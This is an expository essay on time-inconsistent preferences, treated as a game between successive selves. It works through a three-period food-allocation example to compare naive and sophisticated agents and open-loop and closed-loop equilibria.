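# Consistent planning as a game between successive selves, with its open-loop and closed-loop equilibria

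## Why plans change, and how a person becomes several players

Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) gives the everyday example of a person who resolves this year to start saving next year but, when next year arrives, prefers to wait another year. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent because the plan that is best by today's preferences is not best by tomorrow's, even without a surprise such as a job loss.

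To work out what such a person can sensibly do, the theory of consistent planning treats the person at each date as a separate decision-maker, or self, who controls only that date's action and has that date's preferences. The goal is a plan that no self wants to leave, given what the later selves will do. The economist Robert Strotz proposed the idea in the mid-1950s, and later writers restated it as a problem in game theory. According to the survey *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021), a rigorous version for continuous time had appeared only about a decade earlier.

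### Discounting at a constant rate

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who has a fixed stock to use up between date 0 and date T and who faces no risk. At date τ this consumer ranks consumption paths by the total

∫ λ(t − τ) u[C(t), t] dt,

taken over the whole period. C(t) is consumption at date t, and u is the utility it yields then. The discount function λ gives the weight on utility at a certain distance from the present, with λ(0) = 1. Strotz illustrates the role of distance with a glass of champagne on 26 September. If he looks forward to it because that day is his birthday, the weight stays the same all year, and the reason belongs in u. If the pleasure counts for more as the day draws near, the reason belongs in λ, which shifts forward as the present moves.

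The best plan at date τ spreads the stock so that λ(t − τ) times marginal utility (the gain from a little more consumption) is equal at every date. Otherwise the consumer could gain by moving some consumption to a date where this product is higher. The division between two future dates, t and t + h, therefore depends on the ratio λ(t + h − τ)/λ(t − τ). As τ advances, both dates come closer and this ratio generally changes, so a later self wants a different division and drops the plan.

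For every self to confirm the plan, the ratio must depend only on the gap h between the two dates. Since λ(0) = 1, this means λ(s + h) = λ(s)λ(h) for all s and h, and the only smooth discount functions with that property have the form λ(t) = kᵗ. Each further year of delay then cuts the weight by the same proportion. Strotz called this the harmony case and showed that the condition is necessary and sufficient. In his example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a consumer who divides her spending between those years in 1956 makes the same division in 1957. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, a 2025 paper on dated rewards, adds that a discount function that departs only slightly from this pattern must be close to an exponential one.

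Impatience alone does not make plans change. Someone who halves the weight she puts on utility with every year of delay cares very little about the distant future, but she never revises a plan.

The result depends on Strotz's assumption that every self applies the same λ, measured from its own present. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, calls this time invariance. He distinguishes it from stationarity, which holds when delaying two dated payments equally doesn't change how a person ranks them on a given day. Any two of time consistency, time invariance and stationarity imply the third. A person whose discounting depends on the calendar date can thus be consistent without a constant discount rate. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, describe a group whose members discount at different constant rates. The group can plan consistently,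 provided that the weight on each member's utility shifts with the calendar date in favour of the more patient members.

Halevy also tested the properties separately. Students in Vancouver chose between a sooner payment, of $10 or $100, and a payment one week later. They chose once with the sooner payment immediate and once with it four weeks away (five in a second version), then faced the choice again when that time had passed. More than half of the students were time consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences, so present bias cannot explain their inconsistency. Small sums over a single week are arguably a weak guide to how people save for retirement, but the finding is a reason to distinguish time inconsistency from present bias. The game between selves requires only that the selves disagree, whatever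 the cause.

### Present bias

Much of the literature nonetheless works with one simple form of disagreement. In beta-delta discounting, the person at date t maximises

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …), with β below 1.

The factor δ is an ordinary constant-rate discount, and the factor β applies once to everything after the present. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced this form in 1968 to describe altruism between generations, and Laibson used it for conflict within one person. It approximates the hyperbolic discount functions that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and people, but is much easier to work with. In those functions, the discount rate is high over short delays and low over long ones. Strotz had already guessed that most people overvalue the near future in roughly this way.

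Viewed from date t, utility at t + 2 counts for δ times as much as utility at t + 1, because β multiplies both and cancels. When t + 1 arrives, utility at t + 2 counts for only βδ times as much, so the person's preferences are inconsistent over time.

In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a choice between seven hours of an unpleasant task on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suggest that nearly everyone asked in February would choose the seven hours, but that on 1 April most people would be inclined to wait. Suppose that each hour of work lowers utility by one unit, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. In February both dates are in the future, so the seven hours count as 3.5 and the eight as 4, and the person prefers the earlier date. On 1 April the seven hours count in full while the eight still count as 4, so the person puts the work off.

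### Twelve units over three periods

Most of what follows uses a small example in which a person has 12 units of food to eat over three periods. Food does not spoil and earns no interest. Utility in each period is the natural logarithm of the amount eaten, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The discount factors are again β = 1/2 and δ = 1, the values Laibson used to build intuition in lecture slides posted by GFLEC (2018), a financial-literacy centre.

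Write c₁, c₂ and c₃ for the amounts eaten. The first self wants to maximise

ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, subject to c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = 12.

With utility ln c, marginal utility is 1/c. Setting the weighted marginal utilities equal gives 1/c₁ = 1/(2c₂) = 1/(2c₃), so c₂ and c₃ are each half of c₁. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Internal Conflict & Hyperbolic Discounting* shows that with logarithmic utility the amounts are always proportional to the discount weights. Here the weights are 1, ½ and ½, so the best plan is 6, 3, 3. This is the precommitted plan, which the person would follow if the first self could bind the others.

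The first self eats its 6 units and leaves the other 6. The second self maximises ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃, so it splits the remainder two to one. It eats 4 units instead of the planned 3, and the last self eats the remaining 2.

A naive agent, who makes a new plan at every date and wrongly expects later selves to follow it, consumes along the path 6, 4, 2. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?*, derive a general formula for the share of remaining wealth that this agent consumes. With these numbers, the share is 1/2 in the first period, 2/3 in the second and 1 in the last.

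By its own preferences, the second self gains about 0.08 units of utility by eating 4 and leaving 2 instead of eating 3 and leaving 3. The first self, looking ahead, would count the same change as a loss of about 0.06. This conflict disappears when β = 1. The first self then plans to eat 4, 4, 4, and the second self, finding 8 units left, divides them equally as planned. Ordinary impatience doesn't bring the conflict back. If β = 1 and δ = 1/2, the first self plans to eat roughly 6.86, 3.43, 1.71, and the second self follows that plan.

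### Three responses

Strotz described three ways a person might respond to this conflict. One is to fail to notice it. He called people who do this spendthrifts, and they are now called naive. They keep making new plans and carry out only the first step of each.

A person who does see the conflict may try to precommit by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz's everyday examples include Christmas savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to have his nine-month salary paid over twelve months. In the 12-unit example, the first self could put 3 units in a box that opens only in period 3. The second self would then eat the 3 units within reach and would want more but could not get it. If the alternative is to eat 6, 4 and 2 units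 in the three periods, the first self would give up about a third of a unit for the box.

Laibson argues that many ordinary assets work like the box, since pensions and houses pay off over time but are costly to turn into cash immediately. He estimates that more than two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that US households held at the end of 1994 was illiquid. People also hold such assets for other reasons, such as tax relief or having somewhere to live, so the figure does not measure the demand for commitment.

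Precommitment also has limits. Strotz thought that people do not bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, which makes it valuable to keep options open. Laibson points out that US courts generally refuse to enforce contracts in which a person agrees to penalise her later self for failing to save.

A person who cannot bind her later selves can still use what Strotz called consistent planning, which means rejecting any plan that later selves will not carry out and looking for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow." The later selves' expected behavior limits her choice, much as her budget does. Modern writers call such a person sophisticated, meaning that she correctly predicts what her later selves will do and chooses today's action accordingly. Strotz also derived a formula for the consistent plan in continuous time.

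The evidence on whether real people are naive or sophisticated is mixed. O'Donoghue and Rabin observe that only someone who foresees a problem would pay for a commitment device, so demand for these devices suggests sophistication. But people also repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow, which suggests naivety. Economists therefore also study partial naivety, where a person expects to be biased in future but underestimates by how much. He and Zhou caution against ranking the types, because there is no agreed standard for comparing them and a naive person does not always end up worse off than a sophisticated one.

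### The selves as players

Consistent planning requires knowing which plans a person "will actually follow", and this is hard to determine. Whether the second self follows a plan depends on what it expects the third to do, and the first self must anticipate both. Game theory is the standard tool for analyzing choices that depend on each other in this way.

A player is anyone who makes a choice and has preferences over the results. A strategy tells a player what to do in every situation where they might have to act, including situations that never arise. In the lecture slides *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Sarver (2024) gives the example of a person who must do a task once within four periods. The list "no, yes, no, yes" records whether she would do the task in each period if it were still undone. She does it in period 2, but the list still includes periods 3 and 4.

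A best response is a strategy that serves a player at least as well as any other, given the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Subgame perfection is stricter because it requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every situation the game could reach, whether or not it does. This rules out equilibria that depend on a threat or promise that a player would not carry out when the time came.

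In the 12-unit example the players are the three selves, each of whom moves once.

| Self | Finds | Chooses | Leaves | Wants to maximise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | c₁ | 12 − c₁ | ln c₁ + ½ ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃ |
| Second | 12 − c₁ | c₂ | 12 − c₁ − c₂ | ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃ |
| Third | 12 − c₁ − c₂ | c₃ | 0 | ln c₃ |

The third self has no choice to make and eats whatever is left. The other two disagree only about how to divide what the first self leaves. The first would like equal shares, while the second wants two-thirds for itself. The first self has no later move, so it cannot reward or punish the second and can influence it only through the amount of food it passes on. This amount is the state, meaning whatever earlier choices leave behind that matters for later ones.

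Strotz compared the situation to a family of brothers in which the eldest allocates the yearly proceeds of an estate, knowing that each year one brother will die and the next will take charge. Writers disagree about whether rival selves are a fair picture of one person, but the picture gives the problem a definite form. An intrapersonal equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each self, in which no self can gain by changing only its own choice. The naive path 6, 4, 2 comes instead from mistaken expectations about what later selves will choose. Groneck and colleagues explain that naive and sophisticated agents have the same preferences and would respond in the same way to the same expectations.

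The definition still does not specify what later selves do after a departure, which we need to know to check whether a self gains by departing. Suppose the expected path is 6, 4, 2 and the first self considers eating 7, which leaves 5. The second self might eat its scheduled 4 regardless, leaving 1 for the third. Or it might follow a rule, such as taking two-thirds of whatever it finds, and eat about 3.3, leaving about 1.7. Eating the extra unit gains the first self 0.15 in utility today. By its own reckoning, it loses 0.35 in future utility if the schedule is fixed and only 0.18 if the second self follows the rule.

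An open-loop control is a schedule of actions that does not react to the state, and a closed-loop strategy is a rule that does. He and Zhou note that the two approaches lead to the same path when preferences are time consistent but can give vastly different equilibria when they are not. A self considering a change to its own action therefore has to decide whether to assume that its successors will keep to their schedule or that they will respond to the state they find.

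## Solving the game backwards from the last self

If later selves respond to what they find, a plan has to consist of rules and not just amounts. In the beta-delta model, the self at date t has wealth w and eats some part c of it. The rest earns a gross return R, so the next self starts with R(w − c). In the food example R = 1. Write sₜ(w) for the amount that this self's closed-loop strategy gives at wealth w. A set of such rules, one for each self, is a closed-loop equilibrium if, at every date and every level of wealth, the amount sₜ(w) maximises

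u(c) + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + …),

where the later utilities come from applying the later selves' rules to the wealth R(w − c).

Such an equilibrium is subgame perfect, and we can find it by backward induction. We start with the last self, whose best action doesn't depend on anyone else's rule because it has no successor. Once we know what it will do, we can find the best rule for the self before it, and so on back to the first. This is straightforward as long as each self has exactly one best action at every level of wealth. Ties can complicate it, and Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, show that Strotz's solution may not be well defined when there are infinitely many options.

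### The 12 units, starting from the end

The third self eats whatever it finds, so its rule is s₃(w) = w.

The second self, as before, splits whatever it finds two to one, so s₂(w) = 2w/3.

The first self knows both rules. If it eats c₁ and leaves x = 12 − c₁, the second self will eat 2x/3 and the third x/3. The first self's utility is therefore

ln c₁ + ½ ln(2x/3) + ½ ln(x/3) = ln c₁ + ln x − 0.75.

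This is largest when c₁ and x are equal. The first self eats 6 units, the second eats 4 and the third eats 2.

Eating 7 units instead would lower the first self's utility by about 0.03 on balance, and so would eating only 5.

In *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy*, Laibson (1996) solved the same game for any finite number of periods and any fixed return. He assumed power utility, u(c) = c¹⁻ᶿ/(1 − θ), with the logarithm as the case θ = 1. A higher θ makes utility curve more sharply, so the person is less willing to accept uneven consumption over time. The game has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each self consumes a fixed share of its wealth, though the share differs from date to date.

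The selves in Laibson's model can see everything that earlier selves consumed, but in equilibrium their choices depend only on the date and their current wealth. The last self consumes all remaining wealth regardless of what happened before. The self before it therefore has no reason to consider past consumption either, and the same argument applies to each earlier self, back to the first.

### Why logarithmic utility hides the difference

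The sophisticated path 6, 4, 2 is exactly the path that the naive agent follows. The naive first self expects its successors to divide x equally, so it believes that its utility will be

ln c₁ + ½ ln(x/2) + ½ ln(x/2) = ln c₁ + ln x − 0.69.

The naive agent's calculation differs from the sophisticated agent's only in the constant. She overestimates her utility by about 0.06, but this mistake doesn't depend on c₁, so it doesn't change how much she eats. The logarithm of a share of x is the logarithm of the share plus the logarithm of x, so the way the later selves divide x affects only the constant.

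Robert Pollak proved in 1968 that the two paths coincide under logarithmic utility, for any discount weights and any number of periods. According to Groneck and colleagues, each self in this case eats a fraction 1/(1 + S) of its wealth, where S is the sum of its weights on later periods. For the first self in the example, that is 1/(1 + ½ + ½), or one-half. They point out that, as a result, the naive agent's actual choices are best responses to each other, even though she made each one expecting something that didn't happen.

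This makes logarithmic utility a poor choice for studying the effects of foresight, although it is popular because it simplifies the algebra. Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner point out in *The Neoclassical Growth Model with Time-Inconsistent Decision Making and Perfect Foresight* that Robert Barro's 1999 growth model with logarithmic utility implicitly has a naive consumer, but that many later authors took the consumer to be sophisticated, perhaps because the solution looks consistent.

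### Which agent saves more

With square-root utility the two paths differ. The second self maximises √c + ½√(w − c) and eats 80% of what it finds. A first self that foresees this values leaving x at ½√(0.8x) + ½√(0.2x), or about 0.67√x. It does best by eating 8.28 units, and the path is 8.28, 2.98, 0.74. A naive first self expects x to be divided equally, which would be worth about 0.71√x. It therefore overestimates the value of saving and eats only 8 units. The second self then eats 80% of the remaining 4, and the path is 8, 3.2, 0.8.

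Foresight thus makes this person save less. With utility −1/c, which curves more sharply than the logarithm, foresight makes her save slightly more.

| Utility | θ | Naive path | Sophisticated path |
|---|---|---|---|
| √c | ½ | 8, 3.2, 0.8 | 8.28, 2.98, 0.74 |
| ln c | 1 | 6, 4, 2 | 6, 4, 2 |
| −1/c | 2 | 4.97, 4.12, 2.91 | 4.93, 4.14, 2.93 |

Groneck and colleagues proved that this pattern is general for power utility. At every age, the sophisticated agent saves a larger fraction of her wealth than the naive agent if θ is above 1 and a smaller fraction if θ is below 1. The difference disappears in the last two periods and wherever the two agents expect the same later choices. The result holds for any finite number of periods and any positive discount weights, so it also covers people who give the present too little weight instead of too much.

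Their proof works backwards through the periods, but a shorter argument shows why θ matters. With power utility, the present self values leaving x to later selves at K·x¹⁻ᶿ/(1 − θ), where K depends on how they will divide x. The naive agent expects the division she likes best. The sophisticated agent expects a different one, so she places a lower value on any given x. When θ is below 1, these values are positive, so a lower value means a smaller K. An extra unit left behind, worth K·x⁻ᶿ, is then worth less to her than to the naive agent, and she saves less. When θ is above 1, the values are negative, so a lower value means a larger K. The extra unit is then worth more to her, and she saves more.

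If later selves will divide the savings in a way the present self dislikes, the effect is like a poor return on those savings. A person who doesn't mind uneven consumption over time responds by consuming more now, while a person who does mind saves more to make up for the loss.

People who understand their own present bias do not necessarily save more. Groneck and colleagues explain that the argument that they must do so treats today's self as compensating for naive successors, when the successors are sophisticated too. A campaign to make people aware of their bias would raise saving only if θ is above 1, and economists disagree about whether it is. Many macroeconomic estimates put θ at about 2 or higher, while some work in finance uses 0.5.

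The size of the effect also depends on θ. In a simulated life with θ = 2, the sophisticated agent consumes 0.8% less than the naive agent at the start and 1.4% more at the end. The gaps are much larger with θ = 0.5. They are small when θ is very high, because both agents then keep their consumption almost constant over time.

### When the share depends on wealth

All of this relies on each self consuming a fixed share of its wealth. The shares stay fixed if savings earn a random return, even when the person also chooses how much to put into a risky asset, and Groneck and colleagues show that their result also holds in that case. The argument fails when wages are uncertain or borrowing is limited, because the share a self consumes may then depend on its wealth.

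Their three-period example with logarithmic utility is easy to restate in units of food. Suppose that the person receives 4 units in each period instead of 12 at the start, and can borrow against later deliveries. The third delivery is uncertain and will be either 0.8 or 7.2 units, with equal chances. The discount factors are β = ½ and δ = 1, as before. The naive first self eats 4.90 units and the sophisticated one eats 4.92. (The text of the paper describes the sophisticated agent as saving more in this case, but the figures in its table show her consuming more.)

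The second self holds some food back in case the last delivery is small. The more it inherits, the less this risk matters, and the larger the share it eats. The first self dislikes that, so it has a reason to leave slightly less. If instead the second delivery is uncertain, the second self learns its size before choosing and again eats two-thirds of its total resources. Both types of first self then eat 5.24 units. Salanié and Treich argued in 2006 that, with logarithmic utility, both types also eat the same amount when income in the final period is uncertain, but the case with an uncertain last delivery is a counterexample.

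A difference of 0.02 units in 12 is tiny, and the main result still seems a useful guide. Groneck and colleagues simulated a whole working life and retirement with uncertain wages and no borrowing. The sophisticated agent consumed on average 2.91% more than the naive agent with θ = 0.5 and 0.22% less with θ = 2. With logarithmic utility she consumed 0.22% more, where the simpler model predicts no difference.

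### The modified Euler equation

An Euler equation is the condition that a person cannot gain by moving a little consumption between two neighbouring periods. With ordinary discounting at a constant rate, it is

u′(cₜ) = Rδu′(cₜ₊₁),

where u′ is marginal utility. In the game between selves, this condition needs a correction, because the present self cannot decide what happens to an extra unit that it saves. The next self will eat part of it and pass on the rest.

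Let C′ be the fraction of an extra unit of wealth that the next self consumes. Let Vₜ₊₁(w) be the total utility from date t + 1 onwards, with later periods discounted by δ alone, when the next self starts with wealth w and every self follows the equilibrium rules. The derivation takes three steps.

1. The present self maximises u(c) + βδVₜ₊₁(R(w − c)). At its best choice, u′(cₜ) = βδR·V′ₜ₊₁.
2. The next self solves the same kind of problem one period later, so u′(cₜ₊₁) = βδR·V′ₜ₊₂.
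3. An extra unit at date t + 1 raises consumption then by C′ and raises wealth at t + 2 by R(1 − C′). Therefore V′ₜ₊₁ = C′u′(cₜ₊₁) + δR(1 − C′)V′ₜ₊₂. By step 2, the last term equals (1 − C′)u′(cₜ₊₁)/β.

Putting the third result into the first gives

u′(cₜ) = R[βδC′ + δ(1 − C′)]u′(cₜ₊₁).

The 1/β in step 3 reflects the disagreement between the selves. The next self saves until it values a unit passed on as much as a unit eaten. The present self does not apply the extra β between the next period and later ones, so it values the unit passed on 1/β times as much as the unit eaten.

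In the 12-unit example with logarithmic utility, the second self eats two-thirds of any extra unit, so C′ = 2/3 and the bracket equals ½ × 2/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Marginal utility is 1/6 in the first period and 1/4 in the second, which satisfies the equation because 1/6 = 2/3 × 1/4. For the second and third periods, C′ = 1 because the last self eats everything, and the equation becomes 1/4 = ½ × ½.

With power utility, the equation also gives a quick way to compute the equilibrium. If the next self eats a share m of its wealth, the present self eats the share

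m / (m + [δR¹⁻ᶿ(1 − (1 − β)m)]^(1/θ)).

Laibson derived this formula, which starts from m = 1 for the last self. In the logarithmic example, the second self consumes 2/3 of its wealth and the first consumes 1/2. With a fourth period, the self added at the start would consume 40%.

The bracket in the Euler equation acts as a discount factor between βδ and δ. The present self behaves very impatiently if the next self will spend nearly all of an extra unit of wealth, and almost as if β were 1 if the next self will save most of it. Harris and Laibson (2001), in *Dynamic Choices of Hyperbolic Consumers*, extend the equation to a consumer with uncertain income and a borrowing limit. They conclude that such consumers act as if their impatience rose with the share of extra wealth they will spend in future.

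This can hide a strong present bias. In Laibson's benchmark case, β is 0.6 and δ is 0.99, so the person gives next year's utility a weight of 0.59. But when many years remain, the next self consumes only about 3% of an extra unit of wealth, so the bracket comes to 0.977. An economist who looked at her consumption and assumed constant-rate discounting would conclude that she discounts the future by only 2.3% a year.

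C′ is the share of an extra unit that a self eats, which may differ from the average share it eats. In the example with the uncertain third delivery, the sophisticated second self eats about 43% of its expected wealth but would eat 76% of an extra unit.

The equation must hold on a smooth equilibrium path where no self is at a limit, but a path that satisfies it need not be an equilibrium. In 2021, Blow, Browning and Crawford proposed testing whether some combination of utility function, discount factors and values of C′ satisfies the equation for a given record of consumption and prices. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, proved that some records pass this test even though no sophisticated beta-delta consumer could have produced them. The test treats C′ as a free number, whereas in equilibrium it depends on how sharply utility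 curves at the later consumption levels. Peleg and Yaari had raised another difficulty in 1973. Once we substitute the later rules into the present self's utility, that utility may have more than one peak, and an Euler equation can hold at a lower peak as well as at the highest.

### When the result looks like ordinary maximisation

Laibson's benchmark consumer passes for someone with stable preferences. Blackorby, Nissen and colleagues (1973), in *Consistent Intertemporal Decision Making*, asked when this happens in general, that is, when a single unchanging utility function would lead to the same choices as sophisticated planning. For three periods, their condition is that the first self's utility has the form

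U₁(c₁, c₂, c₃) = F(c₁, U₂(c₂, c₃)),

where U₂ is the second self's utility and F increases with it. Once c₁ is settled, the first self then ranks what remains exactly as the second self does. This amounts to requiring that the selves never disagree, and beta-delta preferences with β below 1 do not meet it.

The condition is certainly sufficient. Blackorby and colleagues also held that it is necessary, but Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, found counterexamples, and one of them covers the 12 units. A person who always maximises

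ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃

also chooses 6, 4, 2. After the first period she divides the remaining 6 units two to one, as she had planned. Her choices match those of the sophisticated beta-delta agent at any level of wealth and any interest rates. Her weights fall by a third and then by a half, so she doesn't discount at a constant rate, but she is consistent because each weight belongs to a calendar date.

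With square-root utility, a similar function works only for a given return. When R = 1, the function √c₁ + 0.6√c₂ + 0.3√c₃ reproduces the path 8.28, 2.98, 0.74. If stored food doubled every period, the second self would eat two-thirds of its wealth instead of 80%, and the weight on c₂ would have to rise from 0.6 to 0.67. Selden and Wei report that no single utility function fits beta-delta choices at all prices when utility has the power form and θ is not 1. They conjecture, but could not prove, that such a function exists exactly when naive and sophisticated choices agree.

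Data from places with different interest rates could therefore distinguish ordinary discounting from the discounting of Laibson's consumer, which a single consumption path cannot do. With θ = 3, ordinary discounting implies that a one-point rise in the interest rate raises consumption growth by a third of a point. For Laibson's benchmark consumer, the increase is only 0.23 points, because a lasting change in the interest rate also changes how much the next self will spend.

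## Open-loop equilibrium: taking later actions as fixed

In backward induction, every self adjusts to the wealth it finds. Suppose instead that each self has a scheduled action and takes it no matter what earlier selves have done. An open-loop equilibrium is a schedule a₁, a₂, …, a_T that no self wants to change on these terms. At every date t, the scheduled action aₜ maximises

Uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a, aₜ₊₁, …, a_T)

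over all the actions a that are possible for self t while the others keep to the schedule.

The condition for a closed-loop equilibrium is similar, except that a self considering a departure takes its successors' rules as fixed rather than their actions. *Closed-loop strong equilibria for time-inconsistent control problems with higher-order moments* (2025) draws the same distinction by what the departing self changes, which is the actions themselves in the open-loop case and the mapping from states to actions in the closed-loop case.

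When there is risk, a schedule may list different actions for different outside events, such as a rise or a fall in share prices, but those actions cannot depend on how earlier selves have changed the person's wealth. Each schedule also applies to only one starting point, as *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control* (2017) points out. A person who starts with 15 units of food instead of 12 needs a new schedule but can still use the rule "eat two-thirds of what you find".

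Researchers use both definitions, and *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) treats the choice between them as a modelling decision. He and Zhou report that most studies of time-inconsistent problems take the closed-loop approach. They favour it too, partly because people's actions naturally depend on their circumstances. Someone whose wealth suddenly rises, for example, would probably consume more. A fixed schedule is more plausible when later selves act without checking what is left, as with a monthly withdrawal that nobody reviews.

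### Why a fixed total makes every plan an equilibrium

Under the plan 1, 1, 10, the first self eats 1 of the 12 units of food, the second eats 1, and the third eats 10. The first self would much rather eat more, but if the later selves' amounts are fixed, only 1 unit is available to it, and eating less would lower its own utility. The other two selves are in the same position, so the plan is an open-loop equilibrium. So is every other way of dividing the 12 units, including 10, 1, 1.

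He and Zhou conclude that the open-loop definition is trivial for the consumption problem that Strotz studied, with time divided into any number of periods. Once a self takes the other selves' consumption as given, the budget leaves exactly one amount for it to consume.

The problem arises even without present bias. If β = 1, all the selves agree that 4, 4, 4 is best, yet 1, 1, 10 is still an open-loop equilibrium. When preferences are time consistent, open-loop and closed-loop solutions lead to the same path if a single planner chooses the whole schedule at once. That result doesn't apply here, because each self chooses only one entry and can't change it unless another self's entry changes too.

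### Who absorbs a change

To give the selves a real choice, we have to specify who eats less if one of them eats more. That depends on what the later selves hold fixed.

Suppose each self decides how much food to leave in store at the end of its period. If the first self eats an extra unit, the second starts with one unit less but still leaves the scheduled amount, so it eats one unit less. The first self therefore divides a fixed amount between c₁ and c₂, and since it gives the second period half the weight of the first, it sets c₂ to half of c₁. The second self divides a fixed amount between c₂ and c₃ in the same way, so the plan is 6.86, 3.43, 1.71.

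Now suppose that each self decides how much to eat, and the last self takes whatever remains. The first self takes c₂ as fixed, so an extra unit eaten in period 1 comes entirely out of c₃. The first self chooses c₁ so that c₃ is half of c₁, the second self chooses c₂ so that c₃ is half of c₂, and the plan is 4.8, 4.8, 2.4.

Each self might also choose what share of the remaining food to eat. If the first self leaves less, the second and third then both eat proportionally less. The first self's best share is one-half and the second's is two-thirds, so the three selves eat 6, 4 and 2, which is the closed-loop answer from backward induction.

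The results differ because they depend on which later self eats less when the first self eats more. At the plan 6, 4, 2, an extra unit is worth about 0.167 to the first self. If the unit comes out of the second self's consumption, the first self loses ½ × ¼ = 0.125, so it would want to eat more than 6. If the unit comes out of the third self's consumption, the first self loses ½ × ½ = 0.25, so it would want to eat less. If two-thirds comes from the second self and one-third from the third, the first self loses 0.167 and is content with 6. In the modified Euler equation, these three assumptions set C′ for the second self at 1, 0 and ⅔ respectively.

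The same calculations for the other two utility functions show how much can depend on the assumption.

| What later selves hold fixed | √c | ln c | −1/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount left in store | 9.14, 2.29, 0.57 | 6.86, 3.43, 1.71 | 5.44, 3.84, 2.72 |
| Amount eaten (the last self takes the rest) | 5.33, 5.33, 1.33 | 4.8, 4.8, 2.4 | 4.43, 4.43, 3.13 |
| Share eaten | 8.28, 2.98, 0.74 | 6, 4, 2 | 4.93, 4.14, 2.93 |

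With square-root utility, the first self eats 9.14 units if its successors have fixed the amounts they leave, but only 5.33 if they have fixed the amounts they eat, even though preferences, food and information are the same in both cases.

When β = 1, all nine entries become 4, 4, 4. At that plan the present self values a unit of food equally in every period, so if it eats more, it doesn't care which of its successors eats less, as it would if the selves disagreed.

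A closed-loop equilibrium does not depend on how we measure the action. "Eat two-thirds of what you find" and "leave one-third of what you find" are the same rule, and a self that departs from it faces the same later behavior under either description. He and Zhou show that this holds in general and count it as another advantage of closed-loop strategies. In their example, an investor's open-loop equilibrium can change when she chooses shares of her wealth instead of dollar amounts.

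### Leaving the adjustment to the end

The plan 4.8, 4.8, 2.4 has a counterpart in financial mathematics. In *Time-inconsistent consumption-investment problems in incomplete markets under general discount functions*, Hamaguchi (2019) studied an investor who consumes and invests up to a date T and also values her wealth at T. In his open-loop equilibrium, an investor who spends a little more today still expects to consume and invest the scheduled amounts afterwards, so only her final wealth changes. Because final wealth can vary, each self has a real choice, and the every-plan result doesn't apply.

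Hamaguchi allows one discount function for consumption and another, λ₂, for final wealth. He proves that the open-loop equilibrium is the plan that maximises the expected value of

∫ u₁(cₛ)/λ₂(s, T) ds + u₂(final wealth),

where λ₂(s, T) is the weight that the self at date s puts on the utility of final wealth. The weights in this expression belong to calendar dates, so it describes a person with consistent preferences. At most one plan maximises it, and the equilibrium is therefore unique if it exists, within a class of plans that satisfy some technical conditions. When both discount functions are exponential with the same rate, the plan is simply the investor's ordinary optimum.

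In the food example, the first and second selves each give the last period a weight of one-half. Dividing by one-half doubles the weight on their own periods, so the corresponding problem is to maximise

2 ln c₁ + 2 ln c₂ + ln c₃,

and the solution is indeed 4.8, 4.8, 2.4.

The discount function for consumption does not appear in the expression. Hamaguchi shows that a plan which is an open-loop equilibrium for one such function is an open-loop equilibrium for all of them. In the food example, the first self could care nothing about the second period, or ten times as much as about its own, and the plan would stay the same, because the first self cannot move food into or out of the second period.

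This makes the problem much easier to solve, because the investor's conflict with herself reduces to a standard maximisation. But it seems unrealistic as a description of saving, because a person who overspends at 30 would have to believe that she will keep to her budget for the next fifty years and that the whole shortfall will come on the last day.

### Strotz's formula

Strotz derived his formula for the consistent plan by holding later consumption fixed. He worked in continuous time, where a single instant is too short for a change in consumption to matter, so he let the self at date τ control consumption over a short interval, from τ to τ + Δτ. Here z(t) is the consistent plan and y(t) is the consumption that this self chooses during its interval. The derivation, in his equations 25 to 34, has the following steps.

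1. Consumption before τ is history, and the self expects consumption after τ + Δτ to follow z(t). Its choice therefore affects only the utility from the interval itself, ∫ λ(t − τ) u[y(t), t] dt, taken from τ to τ + Δτ.
2. The total eaten during the interval has to equal the initial stock minus everything that z assigns to earlier and later dates. Strotz treats this total as a constant. The self can decide when to eat it but not how much to eat.
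3. The best timing makes λ(t − τ) times marginal utility equal throughout the interval. If the discount function falls by 1% over a day, for example, marginal utility has to rise by 1%.
4. As the interval shrinks, only the slope of the discount function at zero distance matters. At date τ, marginal utility has to grow at the rate −λ′(0).
5. The same holds for the self at every other date, so marginal utility grows at the rate −λ′(0) all the way to T. A person with the constant-rate discount function kᵗ would choose the same path if ln k = λ′(0).

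Strotz concluded that a sophisticated person should replace her true discount function with this constant-rate one and then maximise as usual. She discounts the whole future at the rate her true function applies to the very next moment. On a graph, k^(t−τ) is the constant-rate curve tangent to the true discount function at the present date, so the slope there is the only feature of the true function that affects her plan.

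In the period version, the budget constraint in step 2 makes every plan an equilibrium. Strotz gets a definite answer because his selves can rearrange consumption within an interval. A new interval begins at every instant, so the intervals overlap, and their conditions together determine the slope of the whole path.

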